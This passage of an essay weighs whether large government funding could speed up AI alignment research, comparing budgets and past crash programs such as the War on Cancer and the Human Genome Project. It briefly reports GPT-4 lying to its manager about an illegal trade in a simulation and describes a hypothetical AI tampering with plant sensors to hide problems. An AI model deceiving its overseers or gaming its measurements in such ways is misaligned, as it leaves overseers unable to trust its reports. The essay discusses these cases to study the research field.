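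The US Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, has about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British institute's planned annual budget. That is one of the smallest sums in this comparison, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

### The Alignment Project

Spending by the Alignment Project, a grant fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is easier to count because the fund pays only for alignment research. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 new backers had raised the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the charity Schmidt Sciences are also backers, so not all of the £27 million is government spending.

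The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged them on criteria including relevance, feasibility and originality, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60. About one applicant in 13 received money, and the average grant was around £450,000.

The winners work in different fields. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses, another checks them, and both communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. A group that includes economists from Yale and MIT is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict than those of current methods.

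The applications also give a rough idea of how much a grant fund could have spent. Giving all 800 applicants the average grant would have cost about £360 million ($480 million), far less than a megaproject. Grants were capped at £1 million, and a higher cap would have attracted more expensive proposals. But many of the rejected proposals were probably weak, so the fund could not have spent even £360 million without lowering its standards.

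In February 2026 the government said in DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open in the summer. The round did not open, and the UK AI Security Institute now says applications are closed and it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Private donors have moved faster

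In July 2026 a nonprofit called Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The grant is more than four times as large as the Alignment Project's first round. Resolution had opened the month before, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), and Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

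Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need. A small part will go to outside alignment researchers. The organization plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to have AI systems do part of the reasoning. It wants strong reasons to be confident in an AI far more capable than people before anyone trains one. Resolution will pay well above usual nonprofit and university salaries but cannot match the shares that AI companies give their staff. It plans no large training runs, which helps explain how it can attempt this work for less than the price of a frontier model.

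The grant is part of a much larger increase. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and efforts to bring more people into the field. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It expects to commit more than $1 billion for the whole year, over 12 times UK AISI's planned annual budget. Not all of this money is for alignment. One recent grant gives $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which mainly tracks AI progress.

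Other large pledges have even less to do with alignment. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $1 billion in grants over the following year. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the money will fund health research and work on AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. The foundation had earlier committed $25 billion to similar causes without saying when it would spend the money.

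### How far apart the sums are

The table compares each sum with the four companies' planned investment of $725 billion, converting pounds at the rate implied by the Hürriyet figures. Some sums are annual budgets, while others will be spent over several years.

| Money | Purpose | US dollars | How many times larger $725 billion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Testing | 10 million | 72,500 |
| UK AISI, planned annual budget | Mainly testing | 81 million | 9,000 |
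| UK AISI, extra money from October 2026 | Testing, research and standards | 161 million | 4,500 |
| Alignment Project, first round | Alignment research | 36 million | 20,000 |
| Resolution | Alignment research | 160 million | 4,500 |
| Coefficient Giving, expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and recruitment | Over 1 billion | Under 725 |
| Manhattan Project, in today's money | Historical comparison | 24 billion | 30 |
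| 1 percent of US GDP, per year | Any way of reducing AI's existential risk | 310 billion | 2.3 |

The four companies plan to spend about $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the Alignment Project's first round in less than half an hour, the Resolution grant in two hours, and the Manhattan Project in 12 days. A rich government could afford an alignment program. But the companies expect to earn money from the equipment they are buying, and their spending doesn't show how much alignment researchers could use.

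A program the size of the Manhattan Project would cost $24 billion, about 660 times as much as the Alignment Project's first round and 150 times as much as Resolution's grant. Spread over six years, that would be $4 billion a year, around four times what a single donor, Coefficient Giving, expects to commit in 2026. None of these sums includes AI companies' spending on their own safety research, which would narrow the gap further.

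## Can money speed up a field that has no agreed framework?

A government could spend a hundred times more on alignment and still learn little if researchers did not agree on what they were trying to find out. Critics of a megaproject call alignment preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on its basic concepts, problems and tests of success.

The idea of an agreed framework, or paradigm, comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn argued that a paradigm starts with an achievement so convincing that other scientists copy its methods and take up the problems it left open. Before a field has one, rival schools start from their own first principles, collect the facts that suit them and spend much of their effort arguing with one another. One of his examples is the study of electricity in the early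 eighteenth century, when the leading experimenters held many different views of what electricity was. Benjamin Franklin's theory explained enough of their results to give later researchers a common starting point. They could then do what Kuhn called normal science, solving well-defined puzzles without arguing again about the foundations.

Money is easier to use in normal science, where a second laboratory can take on the next puzzle and students can learn the methods from a textbook. Without a paradigm, the second laboratory may define the problem differently, and then neither laboratory can build on the other's results.

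### Does alignment fit the description?

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on how AI safety research could grow, says that the field has no scientific discipline at its base. Researchers borrow ideas from physics, neuroscience, mathematics and computer science, and they formulate the problem inconsistently. According to the essay, the field also has no shared goal comparable to "build a bomb" or "sequence the human genome", and no shared facility comparable to CERN.

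Researchers can disagree about what even a familiar word like "deception" means. In the simulation described earlier, GPT-4 made an illegal trade and gave its manager a false reason for it. A researcher who defines deception by its effects would count this as a clear case. One with a stricter definition would first want evidence that the model represented the true reason internally while giving the false one. A skeptic could reply that the model merely continued a story about insider trading the way such stories usually go. These researchers would run different experiments and disagree about whether a new training method had fixed the problem.

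Researchers also disagree about what counts as alignment research. The forum post *PSA* claims that almost nobody is working directly on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A commenter called this a significant overstatement and asked why a speculative form of interpretability should count as alignment when work that extends current methods does not. The commenter also wanted to include efforts to make commercial models more honest and to understand how their behavior generalizes from training. This broader definition would add many people at the large AI companies to a field that the post considers nearly empty, so a government that wanted to double the field would need to know which definition to use.

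### The parts with shared methods

Interpretability looks more like normal science. Many researchers test the patterns they find inside a model by strengthening or weakening them, so they can compare results. OpenAI, for instance, scored GPT-4's explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, and another team can try to get a better score on the same neurons. A newcomer can learn the method without first deciding what alignment means.

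Training with human feedback also has an established procedure. It and interpretability research made up 63 percent of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, so much of the published work was in areas where one team could readily build on another's.

But researchers can agree on a method without agreeing that it will make AI safe. Even a perfect score on every neuron might not show how the whole model would behave in an untested situation. The term "preparadigmatic" therefore fits the problem of aligning systems more capable than people better than it fits experiments on current models. A government could expand those experiments now, but it would be betting that they are relevant to the harder problem.

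### Why more money might buy the wrong research

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, once hoped the field would acquire a paradigm and speed up, but in *The Field of AI Alignment* he calls that hope "basically dead." Some shared methods have emerged, but in his view they mostly serve easy problems. He compares researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

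Wentworth explains the pattern with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check for themselves. For instance, a system that runs a chemical plant might be able to alter the plant's sensors so that engineers see normal readings. Training the system on those readings would then reward the tampering. After a few months Alice understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges them. He produces some small demonstrations, feels he is making progress and gets another grant.

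Funders can see Bob's demonstrations, but it is very hard to measure whether the demonstrations make a catastrophe less likely. Favoring visible work in grant after grant fills the field with people like Bob, even if every funder is conscientious. The Alignment Project judged applications partly on feasibility, which is a sensible rule for public money but would probably have counted against Alice.

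Expert reviewers only partly solve the problem of choosing which research to fund. In a mature science, reviewers from competing laboratories share standards for good work. Before a field has an agreed framework, the available experts belong to the rival schools, so choosing the reviewers partly decides which school gets the money. A larger budget could make this worse, because the people it funds will later review grants and train students.

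Wentworth also believes that newcomers avoid the hard problems even without pressure from funders. When they can't find a place to start, they turn to a simpler version and then find a reason why it is useful. Company leaders have a different motive for choosing an optimistic theory. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who hears from two prominent safety thinkers and adopts the ideas of the one whose theory seems to let the company keep racing. A government that wanted to stay ahead of China would face the same temptation when choosing a program's director.

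The evidence for this is thin. Wentworth uses invented characters rather than data on grants, and he assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong things, though he acknowledges that many of them would disagree. He also concedes that easy problems could be the right ones. He gives a plausible reason why money might go to the wrong work, but doesn't estimate how much would.

A small budget is not necessarily safer, either. A fund that can support only one applicant in 13 has good reason to choose the proposals most likely to produce something. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* says that funders supported bigger ideas when money for AI safety was plentiful, and turned to the most advanced existing models when it became scarcer. If so, more money could make funders more willing to pay for work like Alice's.

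### Rival bets, longer grants and outsiders

When nobody can tell which approach is right, a funder can pay for several. Suppose a program supports 10 approaches, each with a 5 percent chance of working. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one works is about 40 percent. With 20 approaches, it is about 64 percent.

The approaches may not be independent, though. Suppose they all depend on lessons from today's models holding for much more capable ones, and there is a 50 percent chance that they will. If they do, each approach has a 10 percent chance of working, and if they don't, none can work. Each approach still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the probability that at least one of the ten works falls to 33 percent. Adding more approaches that rely on the same assumption can never raise it above 50 percent. The program would gain more from a few approaches that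 made different assumptions, including some that most reviewers thought were wrong.

Money can also give researchers more time. Alice gave up after a few months, while the European plan for a CERN for AI would let its program directors pursue an idea for five to seven years. Long grants would let researchers work on a problem before they had any results. They would also fund people who never made progress, and the funder would struggle to tell those people from the ones who needed another year.

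Tools are a safer purchase because rival schools of thought can use the same ones. According to *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, independent researchers and small organizations worked largely with models about the size of GPT-2, while the AI companies had most of the equipment. A shared computing center would let these researchers and organizations test their ideas on larger models and find out sooner which ones fail there. It would do less for researchers like Alice, who could not think of an experiment to run.

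Advocates disagree about whom to recruit. Woods and Ace want to bring thousands of people into alignment, and suggest one of these recruits might be a year away from the crucial insight. Wentworth thinks numbers matter less than ability. He blames the field's direction on recruitment through university clubs, which attract ordinary science undergraduates. He says the hard problems require roughly the skill of a postdoctoral physicist. He has tried training people instead and found no substitute for years of technical study. He would also keep the physicists somewhat apart from current alignment researchers so they don't pick up the same habits.

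Public money can attract outsiders, such as the economists who won a grant from the Alignment Project. But a physicist who joins for the grant may continue their favorite physics research and call it alignment work. Wentworth has the impression that physicists see ways into the hard problems, but he bases this partly on people he met at a theory conference, who had already chosen to work on those problems.

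*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* proposes bringing in other disciplines gradually. A few scientists, engineers and policy specialists would work together on a narrow problem, such as one assumption in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use). They would develop a common vocabulary, and successful groups would join with others. If enough of them needed the same expensive equipment, they could ask governments for it together, as particle physicists did with CERN. The essay recommends this over a program in which the government fixes the goal at the start, which could commit the whole field to a mistaken idea of the problem. It acknowledges that academics are unlikely to organize themselves this way at present. Even if they started now, such collaborations could take many years to grow to the size of a megaproject.

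### When is a goal "a Manhattan Project away"?

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) offers a way to judge when a large program would be worthwhile. It argues that whether a government could reach AGI by spending vastly more than anyone else depends on the problem's "surface area", or how easily it divides into parts that many people can work on at once.

Even if the United States had spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature. By 1942 physicists had a list of tasks, including enriching uranium and shaping explosives, and the government could assign people and money to each. Levin and Maas call this stage a "runway", when a very large budget could shorten the remaining work from more than a decade to a few years.

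Three possibilities raised about AGI could also apply to alignment. The field may need more basic research before it reaches a stage where extra money and researchers would speed it up. It may already have reached that stage without researchers realizing it. Or there may never be such a stage, because the last step is a single cheap discovery that thousands more researchers would not bring much closer.

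Levin and Maas list six signs that a runway is near. The table applies them to alignment.

| Sign of a runway | What it would look like | Alignment now |
|---|---|---|
| Known subproblems | A list of tasks that would together achieve the goal | Lists for particular approaches, but no agreed list for the whole problem |
| Known return on resources | Estimates of how far more money, data or compute would advance the work | Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar removes |
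| Dependence on equipment | Progress comes from things money can reliably buy | True of large experiments, much less so of theory |
| Parallel approaches | Several ways around each obstacle | Many approaches, some of which share assumptions |
| Fast feedback | Researchers can test an idea quickly and try again | Often possible on current models, but not on systems that do not exist yet |
| Behavior of informed people | Leading researchers seek much larger budgets and can explain how they would use them | Mixed: the Alignment Project had over 800 applicants, but part of Resolution's grant depends on how well hiring goes |

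Alignment fits the sign about parallel approaches best and the first two signs worst. Levin and Maas want a goal about as clear as detonating an atomic bomb or landing a person on the moon. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* makes a similar objection to the Manhattan Project as a model, calling the goals of AI development amorphous and criticizing people worried about AI safety for not naming specific measurements that would alarm them. Kaushik and Korda also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, a 2023 Vox article, though their main concern is regulation. They point out that a nuclear weapon is a particular device with one purpose, while AI includes everything from social media algorithms to medical diagnosis.

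A program could avoid some of this vagueness by choosing a narrower goal, such as a reliable way to detect when a model's answer contradicts what it has represented internally. Researchers could divide that work into experiments on many models and score the results. They would still have to argue about whether reaching the goal solved enough of the alignment problem to justify the cost.

By this test, alignment as a whole is not a Manhattan Project away, although parts of it might be. A government could still usefully fund basic research to increase the surface area. Levin and Maas very roughly define a Manhattan-scale effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which would be $1.6 billion to $16 billion if measured against Resolution's $160 million. Basic research could start with far less.

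The sixth sign also needs caution. In 2020 Levin and Maas took companies' spending as fairly strong evidence that AGI was not yet on the runway, since no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. Four companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, which shows how quickly informed opinion about AI can change, though it does not prove that AGI is within reach. Alignment researchers cannot now absorb a huge budget, but that could change just as quickly if someone found a good way to divide up the problem.

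### How many researchers would the money buy?

A program with good ideas would still have to hire people to pursue them. If few people can do the work, part of a larger budget will go to raising their pay instead of adding researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, written here as *e*, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1 percent.

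Let *N* be the number of researchers, *w* the pay of each one and *B* the total budget. Suppose that the whole budget goes on pay and that everyone earns the same. Then, with *k* as a constant,

N = kw^e and B = wN

Solving the first equation for *w* gives w = (N/k)^(1/e). Substituting this into the second shows that the budget B is proportional to N^((1+e)/e), so the number of researchers N is proportional to B^(e/(1+e)).

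A field of 100 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year has an annual budget of $20 million. If the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is one third, so the number of researchers grows with the cube root of the budget. If the government doubles the budget to $40 million, the number of researchers rises by only about 26 percent, and each of the 126 now costs about $317,000. Nearly $12 million of the extra $20 million goes to raises for the original 100, and a little over $8 million pays for the 26 new people.

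The raises could keep researchers from leaving for capabilities work, but they do not add people to the field.

Levin and Maas also note that hiring twice as many scientists with doctorates does not reliably produce twice as many theoretical advances. Some will repeat one another's work or wait for the same result, and as more papers appear, a good idea from an unknown author becomes easier to miss. Suppose that research output grows in proportion to N^0.75, where N is the number of researchers, so that doubling the staff increases output by 68 percent. The next table combines this assumption with three possible elasticities. Every figure is a multiple of the starting level.

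| Elasticity | Researchers with 10 times the budget | Output with 10 times the budget | Researchers with 100 times the budget | Output with 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 22 | 10 |

A government that spent 100 times as much would get about three times the research if the elasticity were 0.5, and ten times if it were 2. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because the elasticities and the exponent of 0.75 are assumptions.

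The elasticity of researcher supply depends partly on time. Over one year, a program can mostly hire people who already know the subject, but over ten years higher pay can persuade students to enter it and physicists to retrain. A crash program is therefore likely to pay more for each additional researcher than a program that grows steadily. If Wentworth is right that the hard problems need unusually skilled people, supply will also be less elastic for those problems than for routine experiments.

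A single elasticity may also be misleading if qualified people are already waiting for work. In online debates about alignment funding, some people say low pay and insecure contracts drive good researchers away, while others think promising projects are scarcer than money. The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applicants. If a quarter of them were good enough, a government could hire about 180 research teams at ordinary rates before competition raised anyone's pay. The first few hundred million dollars might then buy much more research than the model implies, and the next few billion much less.

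The model also omits equipment. A program can often buy roughly twice as much computing time with twice the money, as long as it does not buy enough to affect the market price. This favors large experiments over theory, regardless of which is more likely to solve alignment.

### If the researchers were AI systems

AI systems that could do alignment research would change the supply assumption. A program could double its AI workforce by buying twice as much computing and running twice as many copies of a model, without raising salaries or waiting years for new researchers to train. At a constant price for computing, the workforce would grow in direct proportion to the budget. With the same diminishing returns as before, ten times the budget would produce 5.6 times the output, compared with 1.8 times for human researchers with a supply elasticity of 0.5.

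The returns might diminish faster, however. Ten thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes and overlook the same ideas, so they would be a poor substitute for ten rival schools. Using models from several developers would help, though models trained on similar data in similar ways may share weaknesses. The preference for visible results could also become stronger if AI systems improved fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Wentworth lists the hope that future AI will solve the hard problems among the reasons people give for avoiding them. He may be right about their motives, but whether AI systems could do the work is a separate question.

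People would remain a bottleneck as long as they had to choose the problems and check the results. If those tasks make up a fifth of the work, the program could go at most five times as fast, even if AI systems did everything else instantly. To go faster, it would have to hire more people who could judge alignment research, and the supply of such people would still depend on pay and training.

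## What happened when governments rushed money into young sciences?

Governments have tried several times to speed up a science with a sudden increase in funding. Five programs left enough evidence to compare: the American War on Cancer, the doubling of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget, the pursuit of fusion power, the European Union's Human Brain Project and the Human Genome Project. The NIH doubling went to an established science with shared methods, so a missing theory cannot explain the trouble that followed. The other four began with very different amounts of basic knowledge.

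### The War on Cancer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer. Scientists did not yet know what caused most cancers. Pierotti (2017), in *The molecular understanding of cancer*, recalls that they were still arguing over whether the disease came from viruses or exposure to outside agents. The main exception was smoking, which the US Surgeon General had blamed for lung cancer in 1964. The cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman said an all-out effort would be like trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, expected "a massive expansion of well-intentioned mediocrity", as Cook (2010) recounts in *Scientific opposition to the war on cancer*.

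Nixon promised the kind of effort against cancer that had split the atom and put people on the moon, according to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*. He was more careful when he signed the act that December, conceding in his *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* (Nixon, 1971) that nobody could confidently predict the rate of progress in biomedical research. The act let the president appoint the institute's director and receive its budget directly, and it set up a three-member panel to monitor the program. By the mid-1980s, the institute's goal was to halve the cancer death rate by 2000.

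The National Cancer Institute's budget grew quickly. Its *Historical Budget Information* gives appropriations of $492 million in 1973, $815 million in 1977 and $2 billion in 1993. Grants alone rose from $93 million in 1970 to $416 million in 1978, according to *Funding impact of the National Cancer Act and beyond*. But the boom was short, and growth in the institute's spending commitments fell from 20 percent in 1975 to 7 percent in 1978, about the rate of inflation.

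Fifteen years after the act, Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, judged the results by the age-adjusted cancer death rate, which is the number of deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for changes in the population's mix of ages. The rate rose by 8.7 percent between 1962 and 1982. They called some 35 years of work on better treatment "a qualified failure" and wanted more research on prevention.

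They distrusted the survival rates that the institute preferred, because if screening finds more harmless tumors, a larger share of patients survive even though nobody lives longer. In 1974 the wives of the president and vice president were diagnosed with breast cancer, and a public campaign encouraged women to be screened. Reported cases jumped that year, but deaths did not change.

Critics replied in letters to the journal that the verdict came too early. Many people who died of cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed and treated between 1972 and 1975, when the special funding had only just begun. Others wanted to leave out lung cancer, which would have turned an 8 percent rise in the death rate since 1950 into a 13 percent fall. Bailar and Smith answered that lung cancer best illustrated their point, since treatment had failed against it. If they also removed stomach and cervical cancer, whose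 rates had fallen for reasons mostly unrelated to treatment, the overall change was less than 1 percent.

By 1997 the time-lag objection was weaker. Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, found that the cancer death rate in 1994 was 6 percent higher than in 1970. They conceded that deaths from childhood cancers had fallen by about half and credited better treatment for the improved outlook. But children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 cancer deaths in 1993. The overall rate had peaked in 1991 and fallen by 1 percent since. The National Cancer Institute (1997) responded that it had calculated a fall of 2.6 percent. Such figures depend partly on the population statisticians use to adjust for age, because a younger population gives more weight to the age groups in which death rates were already falling.

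By 2023 the cancer death rate had fallen 34 percent from its 1991 peak, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). The society's *Cancer statistics, 2026* estimates that the decline prevented 4.8 million deaths and attributes it to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

NIH's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024) describes a modeling study that tried to separate these causes. The study estimated that advances in prevention, screening and treatment prevented 5.94 million American deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. Prevention and screening accounted for 80 percent of the total. Tobacco control alone prevented almost 3.4 million lung cancer deaths. Treatment prevented about 1.2 million deaths, most of them from breast cancer.

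These five cancers cause less than half of all cancer deaths, and treatment has done more against some of the others. Five-year survival for myeloma, a blood cancer, rose from 32 percent in the mid-1990s to 62 percent for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. For melanoma that had spread to distant parts of the body, it rose from 16 to 35 percent. Finding more harmless tumors is unlikely to explain gains among patients this ill.

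The National Cancer Institute paid for a large search for viruses that cause human cancer. Viruses turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers, but the research produced some of the program's most valuable results. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir of that period, describes a survey of cancer patients for adenoviruses, which cause tumors in newborn hamsters. The survey found no link, so the researchers turned to another family, the retroviruses. Fan (2011), in *Cell Transformation by RNA Viruses*, credits research on tumor viruses with revealing genes that drive cancer, genes that suppress it and the signals that control cell growth. In 1976 Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed that a cancer gene in a chicken virus had come from normal cells, a discovery that won them the 1989 Nobel Prize. According to *Retroviral Antisense Transcripts and Genes*, research on reverse transcriptase, an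 enzyme retroviruses use to copy themselves, later helped scientists discover HIV and develop drugs against it.

Benno Schmidt, who chaired Nixon's cancer panel, later recalled that critics had expected the program to waste money on applied research because scientists lacked the fundamental knowledge to make it productive. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* reports his recollection and quotes Craig Thompson, then the cancer center's president, who prefers to see the act as an investment that paid off over decades. His description is fair, with two limits. Biologists discovered reverse transcriptase in 1970, before the act, and some of the later discoveries would probably have come without it, but more slowly. The largest single reduction in deaths came from discouraging smoking, which was known to be dangerous before the program started. The money sped up biology and contributed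 to some of the better treatments that followed, but it did not produce the quick cure Nixon had asked for.

### Doubling the NIH budget

In 1998 American biomedical research had well-tested methods, a large workforce and a long-established system for judging proposals. A bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. The promise specified an increase in spending but no scientific result.

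The NIH budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66 percent after adjusting for the rising cost of research. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, the economists Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) found no clear evidence of a matching rise in scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at about the same pace as before. They also cite an earlier study that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with others who narrowly missed one. Winning increased publications only slightly, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. Paper counts do not measure quality, and Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that the money may have produced better science than the counts show.

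The slump began as soon as the growth stopped. Congress kept the budget almost flat after 2003, and by 2007 rising research costs had cut its purchasing power by nearly 11 percent. The table shows what happened to applicants for the main type of NIH grant, which pays a scientist to run a laboratory.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from scientists without a previous grant | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
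| Grants to them | 1,484 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Their success rate | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Grants to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Their success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

Although its budget had almost doubled, the NIH awarded fewer of these grants in 2006 than in 1998, partly because each grant had become larger. Scientists responded to the shortage by submitting more proposals, which lowered the success rate further and overloaded the reviewers. In 1998, 61 percent of successful newcomers had won with their original proposal. By 2007, only 28 percent had.

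Much of the harm fell on young researchers. Senior scientists had used the new money to hire postdocs (people with doctorates who work in someone else's laboratory), while the number of senior scientists running laboratories barely changed. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 percent of the larger group trained in the 2000s to find academic research posts. The average age at which scientists won their first main grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005, a trend that began before the doubling and was not reversed by it.

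Freeman and Van Reenen explain the slump with a model that economists normally use for investment in machines:

Kₜ = Iₜ + (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 percent leave each year. To reach 2,000 in five years, it must recruit 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 100 a year to replace those who leave, so openings for newcomers fall by about two-thirds even if the government never cuts the budget. If the field took 20 years to double, recruitment would peak at about 148 a year and then fall by only a third.

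Fast growth is also more disruptive. Opening five laboratories at once is likely to cause more than five times the disruption of opening one. If disruption rises with the square of each year's growth, doubling the field in five years causes four times as much total disruption as doubling it in 20. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen recommend steady increases, with part of each grant set aside to support researchers when growth slows. They also warn that scarce grants may lead scientists to avoid big questions in favor of manageable and fashionable ones.

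The doubling paid for more research, at least while it lasted. But it was an expensive way to build a larger workforce, and the government then failed to support the people it had attracted.

### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. By the mid-1970s, physicists understood the reaction and had used it in hydrogen bombs. Soviet researchers had built a promising doughnut-shaped machine, the tokamak, which uses magnets to hold hot gas away from its walls. But nobody had produced more energy from a controlled reaction than it took to heat the fuel.

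In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, drew up a plan for fusion research with five levels of funding. The four highest levels would lead to a demonstration power plant in 1990, 1993, 1998 and 2005 respectively. At the lowest level, which roughly continued existing spending, the planners thought a practical plant might never be built. In 1980 Congress passed a law that called for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but it did not provide the money. By the 1990s appropriations had fallen below the plan's lowest level.

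Advocates therefore say that fusion failed for lack of money. The 1976 dates are weak support for this, because the planners worked for the agency that would have received the money and could not know what the research would find. In 1982 German physicists discovered a way to run a tokamak that roughly doubles how well it holds its heat. The design of ITER, the international reactor in France, relies on this. A crash program on the 1976 timetable would have had to settle much of its reactor's design without it. The United States also spent $372 million on a different kind of large magnetic fusion machine, then closed it in 1986 without running an experiment. Budget cuts were the immediate reason, but by then tokamaks were performing better.

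ITER has had far more money and has still fallen behind. When its members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the machine to start in 2016. Later cost estimates passed €20 billion. In July 2024 the project proposed starting research in 2034 and using the full fusion fuel in 2039, and expected the delay to add another €5 billion. The seven members make the parts in separate countries. Some large pieces did not fit together accurately enough to weld, and some cooling pipes cracked.

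The National Ignition Facility in California heats fusion fuel with lasers instead of holding it with magnets. The US government spent about $3.5 billion on it, mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them. Its scientists planned to achieve ignition, a reaction that largely heats itself, by 2012. Their simulations had overestimated how well the experiments would perform, and the scientists missed the date by ten years. In December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules of energy from fuel that had received 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electrical grid, so the experiment was still far from a practical way to generate electricity.

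Fusion was probably both underfunded and less ready than its planners believed. With more money, researchers would have built machines sooner and learned from them, including the ones that failed. The record does not show that they would have delivered a power plant by 1990. The money actually spent has bought good knowledge of how hot fuel behaves and, after decades, proof that a controlled reaction can release more energy than reaches the fuel.

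### The Human Brain Project

In 2013, neuroscientists knew a good deal about single nerve cells and the broad functions of brain regions, but had no accepted theory of how the cells produce thought. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had claimed in 2009 that the human brain could be simulated within ten years. The European Commission chose his Human Brain Project as one of its first two "flagship" research programs, each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade.

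The researchers soon fought over the project's purpose. In July 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists threatened in an open letter to boycott the project. They objected to its narrow focus on simulation, the removal of research on thinking and behavior from the core program, and a small group's control over decisions. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in 2015, and the project replaced its leadership and moved toward building shared tools.

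The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It did not simulate a human brain, but it produced detailed maps of the brain and a digital platform, EBRAINS, that researchers still use. The project's change of course suggests that a smaller program for shared infrastructure could have begun several years earlier.

The project's size and international membership still made it an attractive model. In a survey of European AI policy, Stix (2021) named it and CERN as possible models for large AI collaborations. The two are poorly matched, because CERN's users agree on what an accelerator should measure, while the neuroscientists disagreed about whether simulating the whole brain would explain anything.

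### The Human Genome Project

The genome project began in 1990 with the central science in place. Biologists knew that DNA carries genetic instructions written in four chemical letters, and Frederick Sanger had published a practical method for reading their sequence in 1977. The method was too slow and expensive for the roughly 3 billion letters of the human genome. Some biologists opposed the project because they thought it would be dull work and would take money from small laboratories.

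The leaders of the Human Genome Project promised to sequence the human genome in 15 years for about $3 billion. They spent much of the early money on mapping the genome, improving the machines and sequencing the smaller genomes of simpler organisms. Laboratories in six countries then divided the human chromosomes among themselves. In 1996 they agreed to release new stretches of sequence within a day so that others could use and check them.

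The Human Genome Project announced in April 2003 that it had finished, two years early, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Its sequence covered about 92 percent of the genome because the rest was too repetitive to read with the methods of the time. Other researchers completed the sequence in 2022. Competition helped speed up the project after the company Celera announced in 1998 that it would read the genome faster.

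Public funding was mostly responsible for the free and accurate reference sequence of the human genome, and partly responsible for the later fall in the price of sequencing. It did less to fulfill the medical promises, such as President Bill Clinton's statement in 2000 that the genome would revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. The project could divide the sequencing among laboratories and count the letters completed, but research into what the letters do was much harder to divide and measure.

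### Comparing the five programs

| Program | Knowledge at the start | Promise | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
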